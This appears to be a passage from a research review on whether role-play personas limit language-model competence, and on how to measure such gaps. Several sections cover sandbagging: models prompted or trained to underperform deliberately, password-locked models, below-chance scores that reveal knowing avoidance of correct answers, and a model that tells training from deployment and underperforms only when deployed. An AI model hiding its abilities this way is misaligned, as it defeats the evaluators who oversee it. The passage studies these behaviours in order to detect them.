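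Conversation may add to the pressure to be correct. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils that were supposed to keep particular gaps in knowledge and mistaken ideas. They chose conversations in which the pupil had broken its profile at least once, so the study can't show how common leakage is. The pupil used knowledge or methods it shouldn't have had in 67% of violations in a subtraction lesson, 55% in a science lesson and 37% in an addition lesson. In a further 8% to 12% of violations, the pupil showed too much awareness of its own thinking, for example by recognising a mistake it was supposed to keep making.

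The researchers then gave models the teacher's question that had come just before a leak. GPT-5.3-chat, the model that had produced these leaks, broke the subtraction pupil's profile 62% of the time when it saw only the question, and about 90% when it also saw the earlier conversation. Xu and colleagues suggest that a pupil in a lesson has to balance keeping its mistaken ideas against responding to the teacher.

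The choice of cases could explain much of this increase, because every conversation had already led to a leak. When the model wrote new versions of the pupil's earlier lines, the rate was only 70%. The same problem affects the finding that more capable models generally leaked less, since GPT-5.3-chat was the only model tested on its own past failures.

Comparing two settings of GPT-5.5 avoids that problem. With high reasoning effort, the model broke the pupil's profile slightly less often on single questions but more often in conversations. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably help a model stay within a character's limits, and it may give the model more chance to work out the right answer.

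### Accuracy lost to a persona

In other experiments, personas lowered accuracy even when the character was supposed to be an expert. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model. In the main comparison, accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a prompt as short as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a detailed description of the expert. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, so the model couldn't refuse or write a reply in character.

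An expert should know at least as much as the default Assistant, so the character's stated ability can't explain this loss. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. One of their results points to a simpler problem. With the persona of a helpful assistant, much like the model's default character, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The same persona lowered accuracy on a group of miscellaneous subjects by only about 6 points. This persona is unlikely to have made the model lose its knowledge of social science. The extra text probably disrupted how it chose between the answer letters.

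Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) provide a useful control in *Principled Personas*. They gave nine models personas that specified only a name or a favourite colour, then tested them on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. These personas lowered accuracy on average. The largest drop was almost 30 points, but that was for the most harmful name or colour on a single task, and the usual effect was smaller. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

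Accuracy rose slightly with a character's stated education, by an average of 0.7 points for each step from "uneducated" to graduate level. The five steps add up to about 3.5 points, far less than the difference we would expect between real people with no schooling and graduates. If a favourite colour can also lower accuracy, a drop of a few points is weak evidence that a character's stated limits restrict what the model does. For the same reason, the lower scores that personality instructions produced on simple science questions in *More Than Just Style* are weak evidence too.

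Personas with very little knowledge may have a larger effect. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 4* that telling models to be a layperson, a young child or a toddler often reduced accuracy on difficult academic questions. According to Wharton's summary of the study, *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, the toddler prompt consistently reduced accuracy, while the effect of the layperson prompt varied by model. The kindergartener persona in RoleCapBench caused no such loss. Perhaps models are easier to distract when they can only just solve a problem, or more likely to act ignorant when a question is hard.

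Earlier research focused more on prejudice. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gupta and colleagues, *Bias Runs Deep*, which reported implicit biases in how models reason when they have a persona. Such a bias would also be a gate, but it would depend on stereotypes about a group rather than on what the character is supposed to know.

### How much a persona changes decisions

A character's competence also depends on what it is willing to do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK* with 40 stories and scripts. They stopped each story partway through and had each of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continue it by playing the main characters, who all had detailed personas. At each of 3,846 decisions, they also had the model choose again after removing the character's personality and goals, leaving only its name, location and memories of events.

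A separate model rated how forcefully the character acted on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose or cross a line (for example, by using threats or theft). It also judged which steps would suit the persona. The main analysis covered the 2,824 decisions by characters who had shown in interviews that they still knew who they were.

In about three-quarters of these decisions, the model's choice without the persona already suited the character. The persona changed the step to one that suited the character in only 7% of decisions with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 16% to 18% with the other five models. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can choose differently on a second run. But the five-step scale misses changes in what a character does when the force stays the same.

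The persona didn't influence the model's decisions more when the model knew the character well. One character, Isolde, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this in every interview. But when a decision called for force, she backed down, as the model did without her persona. Across all the characters, interview scores for personality had almost no correlation with how often the persona changed a decision.

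Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time, compared with 3% or less when the persona called for yielding, holding or pressing. But crossing a line is the most forceful action on the scale, so any departure from it has to be milder. Characters who should have pressed departed from their personas 14% of the time, mostly by doing something more forceful.

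The choices the model made without a persona are better evidence of caution. They were milder than the persona called for at about one decision in six and more forceful at about one in ten. At decisions that called for force or deception, the model used it 80% of the time with the persona and 66% without. The model's default makes a villain somewhat more restrained, but the villain still uses force or deception most of the time.

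Like the results from the economic games, these results fit a single decision process that each persona adjusts. They are weak evidence about skill, because the researchers measured how forcefully characters acted, not how well their plans worked. Isolde might have been able to plan the attack she decided against.

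## How to test whether a character can reach the model's full competence

Role-play experiments mostly measure what characters usually do, not the best they can do. To find out whether a character can use everything the model knows, researchers have to compare two maximums. The competence gap for a character on a task is:

*competence gap = best accuracy without a persona − best accuracy with the persona*

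In practice, "without a persona" means as the Assistant, the model's default voice.

Both maximums depend on how hard the researchers try, so they have to put equal effort into each. Suppose they test 20 equally good prompts for the Assistant, each on a different set of 500 questions, and the true accuracy is 85%. The best of the 20 will score about 88% by luck. If they try only one prompt for an equally accurate pirate, the pirate will seem about 3 points worse. They can avoid this by choosing the prompts on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another. Giving both characters the same number of attempts at each problem matters even more. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time will solve it at least once in five attempts 99% of the time. The limit on reasoning length also has to be the same, and high enough for a talkative pirate to finish.

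The prompts need some limits. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French dictionary isn't, because the prompt then supplies the skill. The prompt must also leave the character intact. Telling the model that the pirate has a mathematics degree might raise the score, but only by changing the character.

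### Four causes of a gap

| Cause | Example | What should close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The character chooses to fail | A kindergartener deliberately gives a wrong answer | A good reason for the character to succeed |
| The format gets in the way | The pirate's speeches use up the token limit | More room, or a plain line for the answer |
| The skill is gated | The pirate tries, but the model's algebra machinery doesn't run | A change inside the network, or a few training examples |
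| The skill is absent | The pirate relies on separate weights that never learned algebra | Enough training to learn algebra from the beginning |

Deliberate failure is also a gate in the broad sense used so far, but it should have its own row because a character who fails on purpose could stop at any time, which matters if the character is dangerous.

A gap may also depend more on the particular model than on the character. *Decoupling Logic from Persona* (2026) had two small models make decisions while playing the anime characters Goku or Makima. Goku's decisions scored higher with the Llama model (0.72 against 0.62), and Makima's scored higher with the Gemma model (0.53 against 0.45). With only ten runs for each combination, some of these differences may be noise. But if Makima's description implied less skill, we would expect her to do worse in both models.

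### Giving both characters the same questions

Suppose the Assistant gets 85% of questions right and the pirate gets 83%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ:

*N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²*

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. V measures how noisy the comparison is. If the characters answer different questions, V is 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.269, and each character needs about 5,300 questions.

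If the Assistant and the pirate answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference between their scores. Suppose the Assistant alone is right on 4% of the questions and the pirate alone on 2%. Then V is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, and about 1,200 questions are enough. If exactly one of them were right on 20% of the questions instead of 6%, detecting the same 2-point difference would take about 3,900.

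The formula also shows how much to trust a result of "no difference". Poonia and Jain's "good" and "bad" students differed in correctness on 3.7% of about 14,000 questions. A test like that can reliably detect a gap of half a point, so their near-zero result is informative. With 200 questions and 6% of answers changing, a test could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about 200-question tests of long-video QA, where finding no significant difference "establishes very little".

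These numbers assume that the questions are unrelated. When Kotawala treated questions on the same subject as related, the benchmark was too small to separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs on one leaderboard, up from four. A set of algebra problems built from a few templates would have the same weakness. Repeated attempts can average out the noise in a model's answers, but not the noise due to the choice of questions (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025).

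To claim that there is no gap, researchers should decide beforehand the largest gap they would ignore. If they choose 2 points, they can claim equality only when the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between -2 and 2 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such limits with two checks. One compares two samples from the same model, where the test should find no difference, and the other checks that the test detects a known difference. For characters, the first check could compare the Assistant under two wordings of its prompt.

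Paired questions show whether a gap exists but reveal little about its cause. Adding a prompt of equal length about something irrelevant can help researchers identify a problem with the format. Researchers can also count every reply the pirate didn't finish as correct, as *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did with unfinished programs. If that removes the gap, the limit on reply length could explain all of it.

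### Scores below chance

When Llama 3.3 70B was sandbagging, it scored so far below chance that it must usually have identified the correct answers. Psychologists use the same reasoning with patients they suspect of faking memory loss.

Gan and colleagues calculate the lowest expected score for a model whose choices have nothing to do with the correct answers. It equals the share of questions that have the rarest correct letter. On their four-option test, that letter was D, which was correct 23.7% of the time, so guessing would score at least 23.7% on average. When they asked Claude Opus 5 to answer at 20% of its ability and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 30%, both scored 1.2%, or 3 questions out of 250. To score that low, both models must have used their knowledge of the correct answers to avoid them.

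A character who fails more naturally may never score that low. When told to answer as a beginner, GPT-5.6 fell from 96.8% to 32%, with its answers spread fairly evenly over the four letters. Either guessing on 90% of the questions or knowingly choosing wrong answers on two-thirds of them would produce that score. A score below the floor is strong evidence that the model is avoiding correct answers, but a score above it is consistent with all four causes.

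Small models often fail in a different way. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (April 2026), Cacioli told three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to "deliberately underperform" on ten-option questions, where guessing scores 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, and none of the 12 scores fell below chance. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B did get worse, but mainly because it answered E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 points.

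Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when the instruction was more specific. When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi scored as low as 3%, while Llama stayed above chance. Cacioli also told the models to answer as a struggling undergraduate, which changed each model's average accuracy by about 2 points or less.

In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli moved the options to different letters. Llama still chose E about half the time. It answered 72% of questions correctly when the right answer was at E, and 4% when the right answer was at A. But it gave the same letter to the same question only 37% of the time, below the threshold Cacioli had set in advance for showing that it answered by position.

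A weak character could score low on a multiple-choice test because it prefers certain answer letters. Researchers should shuffle the options and check how often the model chooses each letter. Gan and colleagues also corrected for this preference in a version of Qwen3.5-4B that they had trained to imitate a weaker model. Much of its drop in accuracy came from a tendency to answer D. They estimated how much the training had raised or lowered each letter's score, then reversed those changes on new questions. Accuracy rose from 53% to 73%, recovering about half of the loss, so at least that much of the skill was still working.

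### Recovering a skill with a little training

If a small amount of training restores a skill, the model probably had it already. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 with "password-locked" models, which they trained to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the hidden skill without the password.

A single worked example was often enough to recover most of the lost performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on some subjects also restored performance on others, even when each subject had a different password. Examples from one subject are unlikely to teach the facts of another, so the training probably restored access to knowledge the model already had. Examples from subjects the researchers had never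 locked helped much less.

Most of these models learned the skill before the lock. A character's limits may date from pre-training, when the model learned from text by real beginners. Greenblatt and colleagues found that tiny models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards.

Fine-tuning on worked examples was still the most widely adopted method in November 2026, according to Niyigaba and colleagues. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used it on 11 password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap. They got similar results without any training, by changing the activations h at a few layers:

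*h becomes h − ⟨h, v⟩v + t·v*

Here v is a direction of length 1 that separates honest runs from underperforming ones, and t is the model's usual position along v when it answers honestly. The formula replaces the current position with t.

In one small Qwen model, the position was −28 when the skill was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the position to about +31, 61% of the way, and then rose sharply. Setting it to zero, 29% of the way, recovered little accuracy. Weak steering could therefore fail to restore a pirate character's algebra even if a gate is the only obstacle.

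The direction worked across subjects. When fitted on school science questions, it also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous biology. But a direction from models prompted to underperform didn't restore the performance of models that had learned to underperform through training. Researchers would therefore have to search separately for whatever mechanism holds back the kindergartener character.

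Failing to recover a skill doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Le and colleagues added a stronger defence to a locked model that rerouted its activations each time it ran. The model was almost as accurate as before with the password, but neither fine-tuning nor changing the activations recovered more than 19% of the gap without it. On another model with this defence, changing the activations appeared to recover most of the multiple-choice score, but the model's longer text was often incoherent. The recovery was 35% when counting only coherent answers.

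Improved performance can also mislead, because training may remove the character instead of giving it access to the model's full competence. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* describes training that restored performance by making a model worse at following its system prompt, the instructions that set up its role. Researchers therefore have to check that the model still plays the pirate after training. The training should also look like ordinary use, because *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that a model that can tell training from deployment may do well in training and still underperform in deployment.

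Training on a few examples is most useful for telling whether a skill is missing or the character is blocked from using it. If training on 20 examples in one subject closes the performance gap in several others, and the model still plays the character, the model already had the skill. This test can't show whether the character was blocked or failing deliberately, because a little training can fix either.

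### Teaching a skill to only one character

Another way to test for separate machinery is to give the model a skill it has never had. Researchers could invent an arithmetic operation, teach it only in the Assistant's voice, and then have the pirate use it in a story where the pirate knows the rule. Suppose the Assistant reaches 90% after 5,000 examples:

- If the pirate immediately scores about 90%, the characters share the new skill.
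- If the pirate scores 10% but reaches 90% after ten examples, a gate was probably in the way.
- If the pirate needs another 5,000 examples, the Assistant's training did nothing for the pirate, which is what separate machinery predicts.

Researchers should also teach the pirate a different operation and test the Assistant on it. They need a reworded Assistant prompt as a control, because the model might have tied the skill to the exact wording used in training.

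Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, ran a similar experiment, but varied the instructions instead of the character. They taught a model to answer in French written in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the next by 8, and so on, so that "bonjour" becomes "iwwtzge". The model couldn't do this beforehand. They trained it under a special instruction to use the cipher, but it also used the cipher when the prompt only called it a helpful assistant. The skill was far from perfect. With ordinary training, the decoded French scored close to 0 after 5,000 examples and just above 0.20 after 50,000.

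Traits can behave differently. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models rarely gave misaligned answers with an ordinary prompt, but did so readily when told "You are evil". The description of the character seems to control whether the trait appears.

Training doesn't always produce shared machinery, even for identical content. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained small models on English text written in up to eight codes, each with its own token for every word. The models could have done well by using what the codes had in common, but ordinary training didn't find those solutions. With eight codes, a model with 42 million parameters took five times as many steps to reach a particular level of accuracy as it did with one code. The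 experiment is an extreme case, since a pirate character and an assistant character use nearly all the same tokens, but it weakens the assumption that training always merges duplicate skills.

This method of measuring sharing would also work for characters. Researchers would train one model on a skill in one character's voice, a second on the same examples divided between two characters' voices, and a third on the same divided examples but with separate weights for each character. The characters would be sharing almost everything if the second model learned about as fast as the first, and very little if it learned only as fast as the third.

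### Removing a part and comparing the losses

The most direct test of separate machinery is the removal experiment behind the table of predictions at the start. Suppose researchers trace the parts that the Assistant uses for algebra, and separately those that the pirate uses. They use problems with free answers, so guessing scores almost nothing. These invented accuracies show what each hypothesis might produce:

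| Condition | Shared | Gated | Owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, intact model | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pirate, intact model | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Assistant, without the Assistant's part | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pirate, without the Assistant's part | 49% | 7% | 87% |
| Assistant, without the pirate's part | 51% | not tested | 89% |
| Pirate, without the pirate's part | 48% | not tested | 47% |
| Pirate, gate opened | no gate | 86% | no gate |
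| Pirate, gate opened, without the Assistant's part | no gate | 48% | no gate |

If the characters share the machinery, each removal lowers both characters' scores by about 40 points. If each character has separate machinery, each removal lowers one character's score by about 40 points and the other's by about 1. With the gate closed, removing the Assistant's part lowers the Assistant's score by 40 points and the pirate's by only 5, which resembles one of the two results expected from separate machinery. Once researchers open the gate, the same removal lowers the pirate's score by 38 points, so the resemblance disappears.

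Comparing the proportion of correct answers lost gives an earlier warning. A fall from 12% to 7% is a loss of 42%, close to the Assistant's 44%. But on a 200-question test, that is a fall from 24 correct answers to 14, so the proportion would be very uncertain.

Two controls are necessary. Removing random parts of the same size should do little harm, and removing the algebra parts should leave reading scores almost unchanged. Backup parts could still make up for some of the loss, so a small drop in algebra scores under both characters wouldn't show that the removed parts were unimportant.

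### Random directions as a control

Chen and colleagues' personality experiments did not control for the general effect of disturbing the network. Researchers who steer with a vector can control for it by also steering with random vectors of the same length. Suppose a pirate vector lowers algebra accuracy by 7 points. If the random vectors lower it by 6 on average, most of the loss comes from disturbing the network. If they lower it by only 1, the pirate vector has a more specific effect, although that effect may just be longer replies.

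With 20 random directions, the pirate vector would by chance do more damage than all of them about one time in 21. Random directions may be too weak a control, because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. A vector for something unrelated to skill, such as formal writing, would be a useful second control.

The same control applies when steering restores a skill. Le and colleagues moved activations by the same amount along random directions and recovered almost nothing, so the recovery depended on the direction they had found. They also steered models that were already answering honestly along that direction and found no harm.

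### A protocol for a long planning task

Most of these methods come from tests with short questions. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* points out that the study of weak supervision used single-step tasks. Longer tasks make small differences in accuracy easier to detect, because the differences add up. A character who gets 99% of steps right will finish 50 steps without a mistake 61% of the time, while one who gets 98% right will do so 36% of the time. Detecting that 1-point gap with short questions would take thousands of them.

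But long tasks are expensive, so experiments tend to use few of them. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that its comparison of 60 paired tasks could reliably detect only a difference of at least 10 points, and that detecting a 5-point difference would have taken 157 tasks. Both figures assume that nearly all the changes go in the same direction. Two characters would probably each succeed on some tasks where the other failed, so comparing them would take more tasks. If 30% of outcomes differed, detecting a 10-point gap would take about 230 tasks, and a 5-point gap about 930.

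A full test could compare the Assistant with a ruthless shipping magnate. Each would have to schedule a fleet over 50 steps, with limited fuel, fixed deadlines and a port that closes halfway through. The goal is harmless, and both characters want the cargo to arrive on time, so neither has a reason to fail.

1. **Set the rules in advance.** Researchers write 230 tasks that a program can score, and record what they will count as a gap and as no gap. With this many tasks, they could rule out a gap of 10 points but not one of 5.
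2. **Give both characters equal effort.** Each gets ten candidate prompts, tested on 40 separate tasks, and the same tools, token limit and number of attempts. The best prompt for each goes into the main test.
3. **Add controls.** The same 230 tasks also go to a reworded Assistant, an Assistant with a long irrelevant prompt, and an Assistant that only imitates the magnate's style of speech.
4. **Check that the character stays.** Raters who don't know the scores judge every tenth step, including the private reasoning. The main result includes every run, because dropping those where the magnate faded could leave only the easy tasks.
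5. **Find where the plans go wrong.** Researchers give the magnate the Assistant's schedule at step 25, and the Assistant the magnate's. If the magnate then finishes as well as the Assistant, the problem was in making the plan, not carrying it out.
6. **Look for deliberate failure and format problems.** At key decisions, the magnate chooses the fastest of four routes, in shuffled order. Scores well below 25% would show that the model is avoiding the right answer. Researchers also rescore the main test with the magnate's unfinished runs counted as successes.
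7. **Try to recover the skill.** Researchers fine-tune the model on 20 good plans in the magnate's voice for another kind of task where the magnate also does badly, such as scheduling a hospital's operating rooms. They give the Assistant the same training, then retest both on shipping and check that the magnate is still ruthless.
8. **Compare the effects of damage.** Using the version in which the magnate plans best, researchers remove parts specific to planning under each character, with random parts of equal size as a control.

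Analysts of the internal experiments shouldn't know which character produced each run until they have recorded their conclusions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that several methods looked promising only after its investigators knew which models were underperforming, and that this is weak evidence that the methods would have worked without that knowledge. The magnate's language would identify the character in a transcript, so the analysts should see only activations, scores and the positions of the ships.
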